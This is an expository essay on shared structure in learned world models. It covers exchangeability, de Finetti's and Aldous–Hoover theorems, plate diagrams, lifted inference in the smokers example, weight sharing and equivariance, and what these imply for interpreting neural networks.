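# Lifted inference, exchangeability and the search for shared structure in learned world models

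## What repeated structure in a world model is

A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict the present and future state of its environment, or of a situation described in a text. Most environments contain many things of the same kind, such as people, web pages or the pixels of an image. A model can describe the kind once and apply that description to every member, or describe each member separately. For probabilistic models, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out what the single description saves and the limits of those savings. It is harder to tell which approach a neural network uses, because nobody writes its descriptions down. A network may handle a thousand similar objects equally well because one part of it processes all of them, or because a thousand parts each process one.

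Researchers use the term "world model" in several ways. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as a compact representation of an environment that also predicts how the environment may evolve. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that the communities using the term measure different things. A vision researcher may measure how realistic the generated frames are, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) may measure whether an agent performs its task better. Good results on these two measures are not comparable.

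A stricter definition, and the most useful one here, concerns the network's internal activity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require a simple function, such as a linear one, that maps this activity to a simplified state of the world. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room and the simplified state is the robot's position on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can compute the same state directly from the network's input or output. A world model counts as causal if it also predicts some aspect of the network's behavior. One language network trained on Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. The network wrote negative continuations when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

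A program can predict accurately without meeting this definition. For example, it could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game.

### The smokers example

In *Lifted Inference in Statistical Relational Models*, Van den Broeck (2014) works through a standard example in which each of *n* people either smokes or does not. Each person has a random variable, such as Smokes(Alice), that is true or false. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of these values. There are 2ⁿ combinations, more than a million for twenty people, so listing every probability soon becomes impractical.

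A graphical model builds the joint distribution out of small pieces called factors. Each factor depends on only a few variables and returns a non-negative number. To get the probability of a combination, one multiplies all the factors together and divides by a constant *Z*, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one:

P(x) = (1/Z) · φ₁(x) · φ₂(x) · … · φₘ(x)

We can add friendships with a variable Friends(x, y) for every ordered pair of people and one rule: if x smokes and x and y are friends, then y smokes. The rule is only a tendency, so it carries a weight, which Van den Broeck sets at 3.14. Each pair contributes a factor of exp(3.14), about 23, when the rule holds for that pair and a factor of 1 when it fails. If Alice smokes and Bob does not, a state in which Friends(Alice, Bob) is true is about 23 times less probable than the same state with Friends(Alice, Bob) false.

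A ground model is a model written out in full, with separate variables and factors for every individual object. For two people the ground version of the smokers model has six variables and four factors. For a thousand people it has 1,001,000 variables and a million factors, while the rule still fits on one line. As Poole (2015), in *Lifted Inference*, puts the relation between the two, every individual gets its own random variable, but all the instances share the same structure and parameters. (Diagrams of such models often mark the repetition with a box called a plate.)

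The rule also applies, unchanged, to people added later. A 1,001st person adds 2,001 friendship variables and 2,001 factors to the ground model.

### Symmetry, invariance and equivariance

Swapping the names Alice and Bob everywhere in the smokers model leaves the model unchanged. Poole (2024), in *Learning and reasoning about entities and relations under uncertainty*, treats this as the mark of a model about things rather than features, since the names are meaningless. The model must then give the same probability of smoking to people about whom we have the same information. The variables are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged.

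The general idea behind this is symmetry. Geometric Deep Learning's *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, defines a symmetry of an object as a transformation that can be undone and that preserves the object's structure. The symmetries of an object form a group, which means that doing nothing is a symmetry, every symmetry has an inverse in the group, and applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry. Combining three in a row gives the same result whether the first two or the last two are combined first. The reorderings of *n* people form a group with n! members, so the group for three people has six.

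Which transformations qualify depends on what has to stay the same. In *Lifted Variable Elimination*, Taghipour, Fierens and colleagues (2013) discuss people who may or may not attend a workshop, then split them into two types with different tastes. After the split, we can still reorder people within a type but not across types. Information has the same effect in the smokers model. If we learn only that Alice smokes, the others remain interchangeable with each other but not with her.

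A function can respect a symmetry in two ways, and the children's game "Where's Waldo", which Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* uses, has an example of each. "Is Waldo in this picture?" has the same answer if the whole scene shifts to the left (as long as Waldo stays in the frame). That is invariance: the output stays the same when the input is transformed. "Where is Waldo?" has an answer that shifts along with the scene. That is equivariance: the output changes in the corresponding way. For a function *f*, an input *x* and a transformation *g* from the group,

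f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

where ρ(g) stands for what *g* does to outputs. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing. The action on the output can look quite unlike the action on the input. Rotating a brain scan rearranges a whole grid of values, while the matching change to an estimate of the head's orientation is a change to a 3 × 3 matrix. Among the smokers, the total number of smokers is invariant under reordering, and a list of how many smoking friends each person has is equivariant.

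### Behaviour, representation and computation

Three properties of a network are easy to confuse: treating objects alike, having one mechanism for all of them, and doing the computation only once. A network can have the first without the second, or the second without the third.

Symmetric behaviour means that the outputs respect a symmetry, however they are produced. Suppose a table records whether more than half of twenty people smoke, with one row for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of smokers and non-smokers. If every row is right, reordering the people never changes the answer. But the table stores each answer separately, so corrupting one row spoils only that answer and breaks the symmetry only there.

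Networks can also learn symmetric behaviour from their training data, even when it isn't built into their design. One way to encourage this is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data, such as rotated images. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, prove that full augmentation makes ensembles of networks equivariant for a broad range of architectures. Their result applies to the ensemble, so the individual networks can still differ in their internal structure.

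Shared representation means that one set of weights or internal directions serves many instances of the same kind. For example, a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, slides one small template of weights across the whole picture. Dive into Deep Learning counts the weights for an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and an output grid of the same size. If every output has its own weight for every pixel, the layer needs a trillion weights. Requiring translation equivariance makes all positions use the same weights, which reduces the number to about four million, and restricting each output to a 3 × 3 neighbourhood reduces it to nine.

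Weight sharing saves memory and training data but does not by itself reduce computation. After sharing cuts the weights from a trillion to four million, each of the million outputs still sums over a million pixels, so a direct calculation takes as many multiplications as before. The count falls only when each output is restricted to a small neighbourhood, and then to about nine million, because the layer still repeats its nine multiplications at every position.

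Shared computation means doing work once, on a representative or a count, instead of repeating it for every instance. In the smokers example, if everybody is friends with everybody and *k* of the *n* people smoke, the rule fails for exactly the k(n − k) pairs that join a smoker to a non-smoker. The weight of a state is therefore exp(3.14 · (n² − k(n − k))), which depends only on how many people smoke, not on which people. An algorithm can calculate this weight once for each possible *k*, multiply it by the number of states with *k* smokers, and add up the results. With three people, the eight states reduce to four counts, which cover 1, 3, 3 and 1 states, and the probability that all three behave alike is 99.4%. With twenty people, there are 21 counts instead of 1,048,576 states. Taghipour and colleagues use the same method when they replace *N* separate variables with one "counting variable"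 that has N + 1 possible values. Methods that reason about whole groups of interchangeable objects in this way are called lifted inference.

An algorithm that only counts people must treat them symmetrically, because it doesn't use their identities. Shared weights don't guarantee this symmetry. A network could apply the same small function to every person but count the first person's result twice, and its output would then depend on the order of the people.

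A network can behave symmetrically without every layer being symmetric, as Bökman and Kahl (2023) show in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*. For a single linear layer, behaviour does determine structure. *Dive into Deep Learning* proves that such a layer is equivariant to shifts if and only if it uses the same weights at every position. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) extends this link to deeper networks that are identifiable. In these networks, exactly symmetric behaviour forces every layer to be symmetric, leaving aside neurons that take no part in the calculation. Identifiability means, roughly, that any two settings of the weights that compute the same function differ only by an internal relabelling, such as a reordering of the neurons in a layer. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for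 several kinds of network, but it remains a hard open problem for those built on ReLU, a very common activation function.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not guarantee a single shared mechanism. A symmetric layer may contain many separate neurons with matching weights that trade places when the input is transformed. Changing one of these copies would leave the others unchanged, whereas changing a convolution's template alters the response at every position.

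### Why it matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, and repetition among those parts reduces the work. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found families of neurons that are transformed versions of one another, including curve detectors in ten rotated copies. They compare this to finding the same function pasted in many places throughout a computer program. Once you notice the repetition, you only need to understand the function once. Convolution saves even more work, because it leaves one neuron per feature to study instead of tens of thousands of copies at different positions. They call this a key reason why it is plausible to understand InceptionV1 systematically.

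The saving depends on first finding the families, which Olah and colleagues describe as slow work. A neuron within a family may also have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which anyone who treats it as an exact copy will miss.

The forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* presents a more ambitious version of the hope. It argues that if a world model stores all its concepts in a consistent format, researchers could decode that format and read the whole model at once instead of feature by feature. The post also cites evidence against this for the language models of its day. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered accordingly when asked about the tower but did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. Edits to facts about cheese likewise failed to carry over to particular cheeses. The post suggests that a unified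 store either exists but hasn't been found or appears only in more capable systems. That may be right, but the editing results fit equally well with facts being stored in separate places.

Several kinds of evidence help show how much structure networks share. Theorems establish what a given architecture must or cannot do, provided their assumptions hold. Experiments that compare architectures show whether built-in sharing improves accuracy or reduces the data needed, though not what the network without it learned instead. Measurements inside a trained network can find matching weights or a common direction, but the rest of the network may never use them, as Li and colleagues point out. Behavioural tests work even on models whose internals are inaccessible, but a large enough lookup table would also pass them. Interventions, in which researchers change an internal state and observe the effect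 on the output, come closest to showing that one part serves many objects, at least for the inputs they try.

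## Exchangeability and plate models: what interchangeable data imply about hidden causes

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if the order of some observations carries no information, they behave as if one hidden quantity had produced them all. Later theorems extend his result to tables of ratings and networks of friends, and they match the diagrams researchers draw of their models surprisingly well.

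### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

In symbols, random variables X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if, for every reordering π,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n))

When exchangeable variables are each either 0 or 1, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many ones it contains. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first *n* members are exchangeable for every *n*.

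Independent tosses of one coin are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables can also depend on each other. The standard example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back together with a new ball of the same colour, and repeat. After a red draw the chance of another red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the draws are not independent. Yet the three ways of drawing two reds and a blue are equally likely:

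- RRB: 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12
- RBR: 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 = 1/12
- BRR: 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 = 1/12

The denominators are the numbers of balls in the urn at each draw, so they are 2, 3 and 4 in every case. The numerators are 1 and 2 for the two reds and 1 for the blue, and only their order changes. More generally, any particular order with *k* reds in *n* draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

Now take a different experiment. Someone picks a number θ at random between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely, and makes a coin that shows red with probability θ. Given θ, the sequence RRB has probability θ²(1 − θ). To get its overall probability we average over all the coins that might have been made:

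∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

Each of the other sequences also has the same probability in both experiments, so nobody who saw only the colours could tell the experiments apart. The draws in the coin experiment have a common hidden cause, the coin, but the urn produces the same distribution of colours without one.

De Finetti proved that this is no peculiarity of the urn. In the form given by Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution μ on the numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for every *n*,

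P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where *k* is the number of ones. There is only one such μ for each sequence. For Pólya's urn it is the uniform distribution. Statisticians call the right-hand side a mixture: the observations are independent and identically distributed once we know θ, and μ describes our uncertainty about θ.

The theorem also holds for observations that can take more than two values. Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, describe the general case as drawing a probability distribution Θ at random, then drawing every observation independently from Θ. They add that the observed frequencies converge to Θ with probability one, so with enough data one can estimate the hidden Θ accurately. In the urn, the share of red balls converges to a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

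Orbanz and Roy describe exchangeability as an assumption about the source of the data: samples of any size from it would be exchangeable. Using this assumption therefore doesn't require observing infinitely many data points.

Exchangeability alone does not determine what to predict. Suppose two people agree that a source of red and blue is exchangeable, and both see three reds in a row. If one of them started with the uniform μ, the chance of a fourth red is 4/5. The other started out believing that the coin was equally likely to be fair or red on both sides, and so arrives at 17/18. De Finetti's theorem gives no reason to prefer either starting point. More data does not always correct a bad one. If θ is really 0.7, the second person will become permanently certain that the coin is fair as soon as a blue appears. Orbanz and Roy warn that a learner's beliefs can converge to a single wrong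 answer in this way. The theorem also does not specify how fast beliefs converge.

### Finite populations

The theorem requires an infinite sequence and can fail for a finite one. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and we draw both without replacement. The orders RB and BR each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture, the probability of two reds would be ∫ θ² dμ(θ). Two reds are impossible, so this integral is zero and θ must be 0 with probability 1. Two blues are also impossible, so ∫ (1 − θ)² dμ(θ) is zero and θ must be 1 with probability 1. No μ satisfies both conditions, so the draws are not a mixture.

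The mixture representation fails here because the draws are negatively correlated. In a mixture, seeing a red is evidence for a high θ, so it makes another red more likely or leaves its probability unchanged. Drawing without replacement makes another red less likely, because each red drawn leaves one fewer in the urn. Exchangeable sequences allow less negative correlation as they get longer. The two draws from the urn never match, but any three draws with two colours must contain a matching pair, so a third exchangeable draw cannot be added. In general, the correlation between any two of *n* exchangeable variables cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). This lower bound is −1 for two variables, −0.01 for 101 variables, and zero for an infinite sequence.

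So a short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence should be nearly a mixture. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman measured how nearly in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Take the first *k* of *n* exchangeable variables, each with *c* possible values. The variation distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. Diaconis and Freedman proved that the distance from the *k* variables to the closest mixture is at most

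2ck/n

and that, however many values the variables can take, it is at most

k(k − 1)/n

The proof returns to the urn, which now holds *n* balls labelled with the *n* values. Given the urn's contents, exchangeability makes every order of the balls equally likely, so the first *k* variables are *k* draws without replacement. If we put each ball back after drawing it, the draws become independent given the contents, and averaging over the possible contents produces a mixture. The whole error is therefore the difference between drawing with and without replacement.

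When all the balls are different, the two procedures differ only because replacement allows the same ball to come up twice. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair matches with probability 1/n, so the chance of a repeat is at most k(k − 1)/(2n). Doubling this gives the second bound. This is the birthday problem. For 23 draws from 365 balls, the chance of a repeat is at most 69% by this bound, and the true figure is about 51%.

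With only a few colours, a repeated ball is hard to notice, because the colours repeat anyway. For 100 draws out of 10,000, the general bound allows an error of almost 50 percentage points in an event's probability. With two colours, the other bound reduces this to 2 points.

The two-ball urn shows that the general bound can be exact. When k = n = 2, the bound is a distance of 1. Every mixture assigns at least a 1/2 chance to drawing the same colour twice, but this never happens in the urn, so the smallest possible gap is 1/2 and the distance, which is twice the gap, is 1. Interchangeability alone therefore doesn't justify inferring that a hidden θ underlies a group of twenty people. That inference requires the twenty to be a small part of a larger exchangeable population.

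### Partial exchangeability

There is an exact theorem for finite populations if we give up independent draws. Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, set it out for a group of variables and a summary *T* of their values, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. The variables are partially exchangeable with respect to *T* if any two states with the same value of *T* have the same probability. Diaconis and Freedman showed that the distribution is then a mixture of uniform distributions:

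P(x) = Σₜ P(Sₜ) · Uₜ(x)

Here Sₜ is the set of all states whose summary equals *t*, and Uₜ is the uniform distribution over that set. Niepert and Van den Broeck call these sets orbits. This formula can represent the two-ball urn, which de Finetti's formula could not. For the urn, *T* is the number of reds, and only the orbit with one red has any probability. That orbit contains RB and BR, which get 1/2 each.

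However, the hidden quantity is now the number of reds, which is a fact about the data rather than a cause behind them. Knowing θ makes the draws independent, but knowing the number of reds makes them dependent, because we can work out the last draw from the others.

Partial exchangeability also covers populations in which each object has several properties. One of Niepert and Van den Broeck's examples gives every person two variables, for smoking and for cancer, and makes cancer more likely among smokers. The variables are not all exchangeable, because swapping Alice's smoking value with her cancer value can change the probability of a state, but swapping both of Alice's values with Bob's does not. A state can therefore be summarized by the number of people in each of four groups: smokers with cancer, smokers without cancer, non-smokers with cancer, and non-smokers without cancer. For twenty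 people there are about 1.1 trillion states but only 1,771 possible summaries, and inference algorithms can exploit this reduction.

Some choice of *T* always works, since *T* can be the full state, but then every orbit contains a single state and the theorem is trivial. Partial exchangeability is informative only to the extent that *T* takes far fewer values than the state does.

We can use other summaries for data whose order matters. Suppose the probability of a record of rainy (R) and dry (D) days depends only on the first day and on how often each of the steps RR, RD, DR and DD occurs. RRDDR and RDDRR then have the same probability, because both start with R and contain each step once. Orbanz and Roy report a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman that an infinite sequence of this sort is a mixture of Markov chains if the process keeps returning to the states it has visited. In a Markov chain,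 tomorrow's state depends only on today's. The hidden cause is then a table of transition probabilities instead of a single θ.

Exchangeability can also be assumed for quantities other than the observations. It would be unreasonable to treat a series of share prices as exchangeable, but a model may well treat the daily changes in price that way. Orbanz and Roy think that almost any Bayesian model of a time series contains an assumption of this kind.

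### Plates

Researchers often draw a probabilistic model as a diagram, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. A plate is a box around a part of the diagram that repeats once per object, with the same parameters each time. To unroll a plate, we draw all the copies and delete the box.

The simplest plate model has a node θ outside the plate and a node X inside it, with an arrow from θ to X. Unrolled for three tosses, it shows θ with arrows to X₁, X₂ and X₃. The joint probability is the one in de Finetti's formula, with θ drawn from μ and one factor multiplied in for each toss. The tosses in any such model are exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem any infinite exchangeable sequence has a diagram like this.

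Plates can be nested. Suppose we have test scores of pupils in several schools. The school plate contains a separate θ for each school, along with the pupil plate. A further parameter outside both plates describes how much schools vary. With three schools and two pupils in each, unrolling gives three copies of θ and six scores. Reordering pupils within a school or reordering whole schools leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but moving one pupil to another school changes them.

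Plates can also cross. Poole uses grades as an example, where each grade belongs to one student and one course. One plate holds a variable for whether a student is capable, the other a variable for whether a course is difficult, and the grade lies where the plates overlap. For 1,000 students and 100 courses the unrolled model has 101,100 variables. It has just ten parameters. Two of them set the shares of capable students and difficult courses, both 50% in Poole's example. The other eight fill in this table, where each row needs two numbers because the third follows from them:

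| Student | Course | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Difficult | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Capable | Easy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Not capable | Difficult | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Not capable | Easy | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Poole then gives six grades. Student 1 got an A in course 1 and a B in course 2. Student 2 got a C in course 1 and a B in course 3. Student 3's only grade is a B in course 2, and student 4's only grade is a B in course 3. The task is to predict who will do better in course 4, which nobody has taken yet.

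The hidden variables distinguish students 3 and 4, who have the same average in courses with the same average. Students 1 and 2 took course 1 together and did very differently, which makes it 94% probable that student 1 is capable and only 6% probable that student 2 is. A capable student's B suggests that course 2 is difficult (78%), while a weak student's B suggests that course 3 is easy (also 78%). A B in a difficult course is stronger evidence of ability, so the probability that student 3 is capable is 68%, against 32% for student 4, and their chances of an A in course 4 are 49% and 26%. Students 1 and 3 have only a course in common, and student 3 never took course 1, but each student's grades still affect the estimate for the other because the same small table applies to every grade.

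### Crossed plates and the Aldous–Hoover theorem

De Finetti's theorem applies to a list of observations. For a table, such as users' ratings of films, the natural assumption is weaker. The order in which we list the users or the films should not matter, but we can't shuffle the individual ratings, because it may matter a lot which user a rating belongs to. An array is separately exchangeable if its distribution stays the same however we reorder its rows and, independently, its columns.

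MovieLens 100k, a collection of film ratings, shows why this is plausible. Poole quotes its opening, in which user 196 gives film 242 a rating of 3. The numbers 196 and 242 are only names, and names "can be changed or exchanged with exactly same meaning". The rating is different, since a 3 is worse than a 4, and so is the time stamp that comes with every rating. If tastes change over the years, the time of a rating carries information that is lost if we assume exchangeability.

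David Aldous and Douglas Hoover found what takes the place of de Finetti's formula. In Orbanz and Roy's account, an infinite array is separately exchangeable if and only if we can generate it as

Xᵢⱼ = F(Uᵢ, Vⱼ, Wᵢⱼ)

where the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution as whole arrays. Each row *i* has its own random number Uᵢ, each column *j* has its own Vⱼ, and each entry has its own Wᵢⱼ. All of these are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *F* is a function that may itself be random, drawn once for the whole array. De Finetti's theorem has the same form with fewer arguments, Xᵢ = F(Uᵢ).

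This is the crossed-plate diagram written as an equation. Uᵢ sits in the user plate, Vⱼ in the film plate, Wᵢⱼ where they overlap, and *F* outside both. The grades model has this form. A student is capable if Uᵢ is below 0.5, and a course is difficult if Vⱼ is below 0.5. When a capable student takes a difficult course, the grade is an A if Wᵢⱼ is below 0.5, a B if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and a C if it is above 0.9.

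A single number between 0 and 1 can describe any number of separate traits in a person's taste, because its infinitely many digits can encode them and *F* can decode them. The theorem guarantees that there is a factor for each user, a factor for each film and some leftover chance, but it doesn't limit how complicated they are.

Matrix factorisation, which Poole describes, is a practical Aldous–Hoover model with a very restricted *F*. Each person and each film has a short list of numbers called an embedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the person likes the film. The theorem justifies having one description per person and one per film, but the modeller chooses to multiply them.

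### Relations among members of one population

Crossed plates work badly when the rows and the columns are the same objects. For Friends(x, y), the relation from the smokers example, we could cross one plate of people with another, but nothing in the diagram would connect Alice in the first plate with Alice in the second.

We can see how bad this is by requiring friendship to be mutual, so that Friends(Alice, Bob) always equals Friends(Bob, Alice). With crossed plates, the array's distribution must stay the same when we reorder the columns and leave the rows alone. Swapping the Alice and Carol columns turns Friends(Bob, Alice) into Friends(Bob, Carol), so Friends(Alice, Bob) must also always equal Friends(Bob, Carol). Repeating the argument makes every entry equal, which means that either everybody is friends with everybody or nobody has any friends.

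The right assumption here is joint exchangeability, which means that the distribution stays the same when we apply one and the same reordering to the rows and the columns. The Aldous–Hoover theorem has a version for this case:

Xᵢⱼ = F(Uᵢ, Uⱼ, W₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎)

Each person now has a single number, used for both their row and their column. The two entries for a pair also share one W, so friendship is mutual if *F* is symmetric in its first two arguments.

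If the array is infinite and exchangeable, the probability that two people are friends does not depend on how many other people there are. If that probability is 1%, each person has about ten friends in a town of 1,000 and about 10,000 in a city of a million. Real friendship networks don't grow like this. They are sparse, and Orbanz and Roy treat sparse networks as a case where these models and exchangeability contradict each other. The infinite theory fits a relation such as "could plausibly get on with" better than one such as "sends a birthday card to".

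Relational templates represent relations within a population with variables that range over objects. In the rule "if x smokes and x and y are friends, then y smokes", both occurrences of *x* stand for the same person, which a plate diagram cannot express. Heckerman, Meek and Koller (2004), in *Probabilistic Models for Relational Data*, introduced a graphical language that builds on the entity-relationship diagrams used in database design and is more expressive than plates.

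Family trees also need this extra power. Koller's *Probabilistic Models of Relational Domains* gives one genotype variable each to Homer, Marge, Bart, Lisa, Maggie and other relatives. Every child's genotype depends in the same way on the genotypes of the mother and father. But the parents belong to the same population as the child, so arrows run from some copies of the genotype variable to others. A plate around a single genotype node cannot show which copies are connected.

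A repeated letter also expresses identity, which is stronger than similarity. In Poole's example, you can fly from A to B with a stopover if there is some airport C with a flight from A to C and another from C to B. The second flight must leave from the same airport where the first one lands, not just a similar one. Poole points out that embeddings measure how similar two things are, so they cannot express this condition by themselves.

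Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 14.3*, say that people want to use such templates to build a model before knowing the individuals, learn it from one set, and apply it to new ones. Templates keep the symmetry that makes this reasonable. Niepert and Van den Broeck show that the smoking variables in the smokers model are exchangeable once we sum over all possible friendships. Observing who is friends with whom breaks this symmetry, as does learning that Alice smokes.

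Applying a template to a larger group can still go wrong in a way that is hard to see from the one-line rule. In another of Niepert and Van den Broeck's models, each ordered pair of smokers, including a smoker paired with themselves, multiplies the probability of a state by exp(1.5). If Alice is the only person in the model, the probability that she smokes is 82%. Adding Bob, about whom we know nothing, raises it to 98.7%. The model is exchangeable at every size, but the models of different sizes do not describe parts of one infinite sequence, so de Finetti's theorem does not give them a shared θ.

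Poole describes a general problem with weighted rules like these. As the number of related objects grows without limit, the rules' predictions either don't depend on those objects, approach 0 or 1, or depend on large numbers cancelling in an unstable way. The grades model avoids this particular problem because adding a student without any grades doesn't change anyone else's probabilities.

### Recursion and repeated subgraphs

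In a family tree, a person's genotype depends on their two parents' genotypes, which depend on the four grandparents' genotypes by the same rule. Computer programs have this recursive structure when a function calls itself. In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to draw such programs as causal diagrams with symmetry.

Wentworth's example is the factorial function, which returns 1 if *n* is 0 and otherwise returns n · f(n − 1). We draw a node for each intermediate calculation: the test whether *n* is 0, the subtraction, the multiplication, and the choice between the two results. We put all the nodes for one call in a box. The recursive call leads to another box with the same contents, and so on without end. Each function call is a repeated subgraph, so the infinite diagram has a finite description. Running it still takes finite time. Computing f(3) requires only four boxes, because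 *n* is 0 in the fourth and the result there doesn't depend on anything below it. Wentworth claims that we can draw any computable function this way, using a diagram that is either finite or built of repeating parts.

The diagram shows how a program reaches its result as well as what the result is. It has a node for f(3), so we can work out what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11. We set that node to 11 and follow the arrows, which gives 4 · 11 = 44 for f(4) and 5 · 44 = 220 for f(5), instead of the usual 120.

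Repetition here is looser than exchangeability. We can swap the copies inside a plate because they don't feed into one another, but we can't swap the boxes for f(3) and f(4) because the first feeds into the second. The number of copies used also depends on the input, whereas unrolling a plate requires knowing the number of objects beforehand.

Wentworth wanted to use these diagrams for learning. A learner would prefer diagrams with short descriptions, and could shorten a description only by reusing a subgraph. This resembles Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that reproduces the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. One commenter objected that the proposal is ordinary program-length induction with a different constant. Diagrams of this kind can simulate any computer, so any short program has a diagram that is longer by at most a fixed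 amount needed for the translation. Rule 110 supports the objection. It is a row of cells that all follow one small update rule, so its diagram consists of copies of a single piece, yet with the right starting row it can carry out any computation.

Wentworth replied by contrasting the string 123123123…, which contains copies of itself, with 123456789101112…, which never repeats although a short program can print it. His learner would look for diagrams with the first kind of pattern, not the second. Another commenter was not persuaded, and thought one could make the second kind of diagram repeat by giving each copy some extra state to pass along.

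I'd agree with the commenters if we only want to predict outputs, because the conversion preserves them and a constant matters little once there is enough data.

But the conversion also changes the diagram. Two programs can have the same outputs and still give different answers about what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11, and Wentworth drew the diagrams to answer questions like that. He also hoped to use partial knowledge of a system's internals, such as the voltages on a few wires of a chip, to rule out programs even when they fit its outputs. The constant in the objection doesn't affect either use. His proposal left open how to learn such diagrams from data, so there was no algorithm whose results could settle the dispute.

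### What a learner has to store

De Finetti's theorem proves that θ exists as a mathematical object whenever an infinite sequence is exchangeable. The theorem does not imply that a system represents θ internally if it predicts the sequence well.

Pólya's urn illustrates the gap. After *k* reds in *n* draws, the chance that the next ball is red is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One program could compute this by keeping a probability for every possible value of θ and updating them all after each draw, as a Bayesian statistician would. Another could store only *k* and *n* and apply the formula. A third could look up the answer in a table with a separate row for every sequence of past draws. All three make the same predictions, and the theorem holds for the data whichever program we use.

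Looking inside a program does not always settle the matter either. The second program has no variable for θ, but its two counts determine the first program's posterior distribution over θ, so a researcher could still read an estimate of θ from its memory. For arrays, the hidden numbers in the Aldous–Hoover theorem are also not unique. Replacing every Uᵢ by 1 − Uᵢ and adjusting *F* to match gives the same distribution of ratings, so a network could have a good description of each user that looks nothing like the one a researcher had in mind.

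A trained network may not meet the theorem's assumption of exchangeability. Its predictions can change with the order of the examples even when the source of its data is exchangeable, and whether this happens in language models is an open question. When predictions depend on order, no single μ describes them, even if one describes the data perfectly.

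## Lifted inference: computing once for all interchangeable objects

When objects are interchangeable, an algorithm that works through the ground model repeats the same calculation for each of them. Lifted inference does the calculation once and accounts for the repetition with a power or a count. The general problem goes back to Poole's *First-order probabilistic inference* (2003), which uses a crime as its example.

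A witness saw a very tall person with purple hair and a purple car commit the crime. Joe has purple hair, a purple car and big feet. The probability that Joe is guilty depends on how many other people live in the town, even if we know nothing about them. Suppose, to simplify, that exactly one inhabitant is guilty, everyone is equally likely at first to be that person, and one innocent person in 10,000 fits the description. If Joe fits it, he is guilty with probability 91% in a town of 1,001 people and 1% in a city of 1,000,001.

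Poole's model has six variables per person (sex, height, shoe size, hair colour, car colour and guilt) and one for how conservative the town is, which affects how common purple hair is. For 10,000 people, the ground model has 60,001 variables. Poole's algorithm handles Joe separately and everybody else as one group, and uses the group's size in the calculation.

### Solving one case and raising it to a power

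To find the probability that Alice smokes, we have to add up the weights of all the states in which she does. Variable elimination, a standard exact method, does this one variable at a time. It sums out a variable by multiplying the factors that contain it, adding up the products over its possible values, and replacing the old factors with the result.

In the smokers model, each friendship variable, such as Friends(Alice, Bob), appears in only one factor. If Alice smokes and Bob does not, the factor is 1 when they are friends and 23.1 when they are not, so the sum is 24.1. In every other case the factor is 23.1 whether or not they are friends, and the sum is 46.2. Summing out the friendship leaves a small factor that depends only on whether Alice and Bob smoke. With a thousand people, ordinary variable elimination repeats this calculation a million times, while lifted variable elimination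 does it once because the rule and its weight are the same for every pair.

Sometimes we also have to multiply the results together, and then a single power replaces a long product. Van den Broeck (2015), in *Towards High-Level Probabilistic Reasoning with Lifted Inference*, gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a billion, independently of everyone else. The probability that at least one of seven billion people has it is

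1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.999

An algorithm that works on the ground model has to multiply seven billion numbers, while repeated squaring computes the same product as a power in a few dozen multiplications.

The cases can also share a cause, as long as they are independent once we fix it. In the workshop example of Taghipour and colleagues, the topic affects whether each person attends, and attendance affects whether the workshop becomes a series. Their illustrative factors involve two possible topics. Summing out one person's attendance gives 5 for one topic and 6 for the other if there is a series, and 7 and 6 if there is not. For *N* people the total weights are

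series: 5ᴺ + 6ᴺ  no series: 7ᴺ + 6ᴺ

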